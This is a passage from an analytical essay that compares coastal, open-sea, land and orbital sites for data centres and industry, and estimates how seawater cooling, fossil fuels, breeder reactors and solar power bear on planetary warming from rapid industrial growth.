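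No comparable estimate exists for the open sea. HiCloud's undersea data centre near Shanghai costs $9.5 billion per GW of planned capacity. In Forethought's grid-connected case on land, everything except computing hardware costs $12 billion per GW. The two figures may not cover the same items, but they don't suggest that building at sea is dramatically cheaper.

| | Coast | Open sea | Dry land | Orbit |
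|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface needed to shed 1 GW | 0.05 square kilometres, in seawater | 0.05 square kilometres, in seawater | 2 square kilometres, in air | 1.2 to 1.6 square kilometres of radiator |
| Power | Grid, reactors, offshore wind | Wind, waves, floating reactors | Grid, reactors, gas, solar | Nearly constant sunlight |
| Materials | By ship | By ship | By rail or road, often close to mines | By rocket |
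| Repair | Easy | Slow, depends on weather | Easy | Not practical |
| Exposure to attack | Within reach of navies | Hard to guard | Easiest to guard or bury | Easy to see and destroy |

Cooling in orbit is easier than it sounds. A radiator at 20 °C sheds a net 633 watts per square metre, after subtracting the heat it absorbs from the Sun and Earth. At 40 °C it sheds 866, so it needs somewhat less area than an air cooler on the ground to shed the same heat. Forethought expects radiators to make up 2 to 5% of the total cost. That estimate assumes carbon-fibre panels that shed at least 175 watts per kilogram, which nobody has yet used in space on this scale. The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram.

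The consultancy BCG is less optimistic and lists cooling and repair as the main remaining bottlenecks. A reader commenting on *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* accepts that separate satellites could be cheaper to cool than buildings on Earth. But the reader says a single large station would need heavy coolant pipes about a metre wide, and a leak in one could disable everything.

The main attraction of orbit is power. On the ground, a continuous kilowatt of off-grid electricity takes about $5,600 of equipment if gas turbines back up the solar panels, or $20,300 if batteries do. The panels for a continuous kilowatt in orbit cost $1,200 to make and weigh 17.6 kilograms. Including launch, they cost about $27,500 at today's launch price, and would cost about $3,000 at $100 per kilogram.

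The largest drawback is that nobody can replace failed chips in orbit. About 9% of chips fail each year, so a data centre there would lose 38% of its computing power in five years. Satellites would also be easy to destroy, though hard to steal data from. One anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars, several times the price of the satellite it hits, but the debris could destroy many others.

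SpaceX plans to build orbital data centres anyway. According to RCR Wireless' *The data center in space is a gamble on five numbers* (2026), the company's first satellite design is 70 metres long and runs 120 kW of computing, and a new factory in Texas is meant to produce 1 GW a year by late 2027. At 120 kW each, that would be more than 8,000 satellites a year.

For industry as a whole, the coast looks like the best site until it fills up. It has cheap cooling, ports, power lines and technicians, and ships can bring in ore and machinery cheaply. Power plants would gain more than data centres, because they shed more heat. The open sea offers more room but makes repair and defence harder. Rivals who feared attack might prefer to build inland or underground and accept the extra cost of air cooling.

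### Whether cheap cooling could cancel the ocean's delay

The ocean delays surface warming wherever industry builds, even if every factory is inland. Building at sea could shorten the time left only by making industry grow faster. To find the break-even point, imagine an Earth without the delay, where industry has no seawater cooling and grows at a rate r. On the real Earth, with both the delay and the cooling, industry grows at a faster rate r′. The surface warms by 12 degrees at the same time on both if

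r′/r = 1 + ln(m)/ln(340)

Here 340 is the factor by which today's energy use has to grow to eventually cause 12 degrees of warming, and m is the factor by which industry grows during the delay at the faster rate. For an industry that would otherwise double every year, m is 8.2, so its growth rate has to rise by 36%, which would shorten its doubling time from 12 months to less than 9.

The next step is to convert this into a saving in cost. If industry reinvests its output, its growth rate is roughly

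g = y/c − d

where y is the output a unit of industry can reinvest each year, c is the cost of building that unit and d is the share of equipment that wears out each year, taken here as 10%. Cheaper cooling lowers c.

| Growth without seawater cooling | Rise in growth rate needed to cancel the delay | Cut in cost needed | Rise in growth rate from a 5% cut in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 8% | 1% | 32% |
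| 15% a year | 18% | 10% | 9% |
| Doubling every two years | 26% | 17% | 7% |
| Doubling every year | 36% | 24% | 6% |

Seawater cooling would probably cut the cost of a data centre by about 5%. Forethought's figure of $3 billion for cooling is 7 to 8% of the cost of a data centre on land, which is the most that free cooling could save. Seawater cooling isn't free, and it would save even less with chips that can run on warm coolant.

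Seawater cooling would also let power plants produce more electricity. With steam at 560 kelvin, the efficiency limit is 42% if air cooling condenses the steam at 50 °C and 47% if seawater condenses it at 25 °C, so the same plant could produce up to 11% more. If power plants made up a quarter of the industry's cost, this would be worth about 2.5%. Together with free cooling for everything else, the saving would be about 10%. That is just enough to cancel the delay at 15% growth, but less than half of what would be needed if the industry doubled every year.

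Cooling is a small share of the cost today because chips are so expensive. Without the computing hardware, cooling would be a quarter of the cost in Forethought's grid-connected case, and free cooling would then save roughly enough to cancel the delay at yearly doubling. But machines that could make chips for almost nothing could presumably make fans and radiators cheaply too.

The first row of the table misleadingly implies that a tiny saving would cancel the delay at 2% growth. The cost of machines probably does not limit an economy growing that slowly. Workers, demand or deliberate restraint would limit it, and cheaper cooling would change none of these. A 5% saving would then give industry a one-time gain of about two and a half years, compared with an ocean delay of 24 years.

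A 5% saving would bring 12 degrees of warming forward by about three and a half years if industry grew 15% a year, and by seven months if it doubled every year. The saving on cooling alone would therefore offset about half of the delay in warming that the ocean provides in the first case, and a fifth in the second. Cheap shipping and free space at sea might add to the gain, though industry on land could also use ports.

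### Growth without fuel from the sea

Fusion would not need fuel from the sea, because lakes and rivers could supply enough deuterium to overheat the planet. If fusion never became practical, industry would need another energy source. Nachtrieb and Smith put the energy in the world's coal at 578,000 EJ, compared with 33,000 EJ in oil and 27,000 EJ in natural gas. Known uranium on land would add only 5,600 EJ in today's reactors, but about 870,000 EJ in breeder reactors. The table shows how long all of these would last if industry used nothing else, assuming the uranium was used in breeders.

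| Growth of energy use | Years until the fuels run out | Surface warming from waste heat by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 190 | 1 degree |
| 15% a year | 39 | 5 degrees |
| Doubling every two years | 19 | 7 degrees |
| Doubling every year | 11 | 9 degrees |

The heat from burning these fuels would not bring warming to the 12-degree threshold at any of these growth rates, but their carbon dioxide probably would. Burning all the coal, oil and gas would release roughly 16 trillion tonnes of carbon, some 1,600 times present yearly emissions. If between 60% and all of it stayed in the air, carbon dioxide would reach 5,000 to 8,000 parts per million. If each doubling trapped another 3.4 watts per square metre, the surface would eventually warm by 13 to 15 degrees, about 60% of it within two decades of the gas reaching the air. This estimate is rough because the climate may respond differently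 at such high levels. It also includes coal that nobody could mine at a profit today, and proven reserves are only about a twentieth of the total.

Breeder reactors could also run on uranium from ordinary rock. Granite contains about 3 grams of uranium per tonne, enough for a breeder to produce nearly nine times as much heat as a tonne of coal. At 2% growth, industry would be using 11 PW by the time the surface had warmed by 12 degrees. Supplying that from granite would require processing about 1.4 trillion tonnes a year, some 14 times the mass of all materials the world now extracts. Nobody has tried to extract uranium from such poor ore on a large scale, but an industry using 550 times today's energy could probably manage it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also doubts that material shortages would stop industrial growth early.

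Sunlight is the least dangerous of the large energy sources on land. About 28 PW of it reaches the ground there. Covering all the land with ordinary panels would produce 5.6 PW of electricity, 280 times present energy use, and add about 4 PW of heat because the panels are darker than the ground. This added heat would eventually cause about 7 degrees of warming, but people would lose their farmland to the panels well before then.

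Shulman, in the conversation with Wiblin, suggests that harvesting 5 to 10% of the sunlight reaching Earth is close to the most energy the planet could sustainably use. This is 10 to 20 PW, more than ordinary panels could supply from all the world's land. Even perfectly black and efficient panels would add at least 3 to 6 PW of heat at that scale, eventually warming the planet by 5 to 11 degrees. The suggested limit may therefore be too high if people still want to live on Earth.
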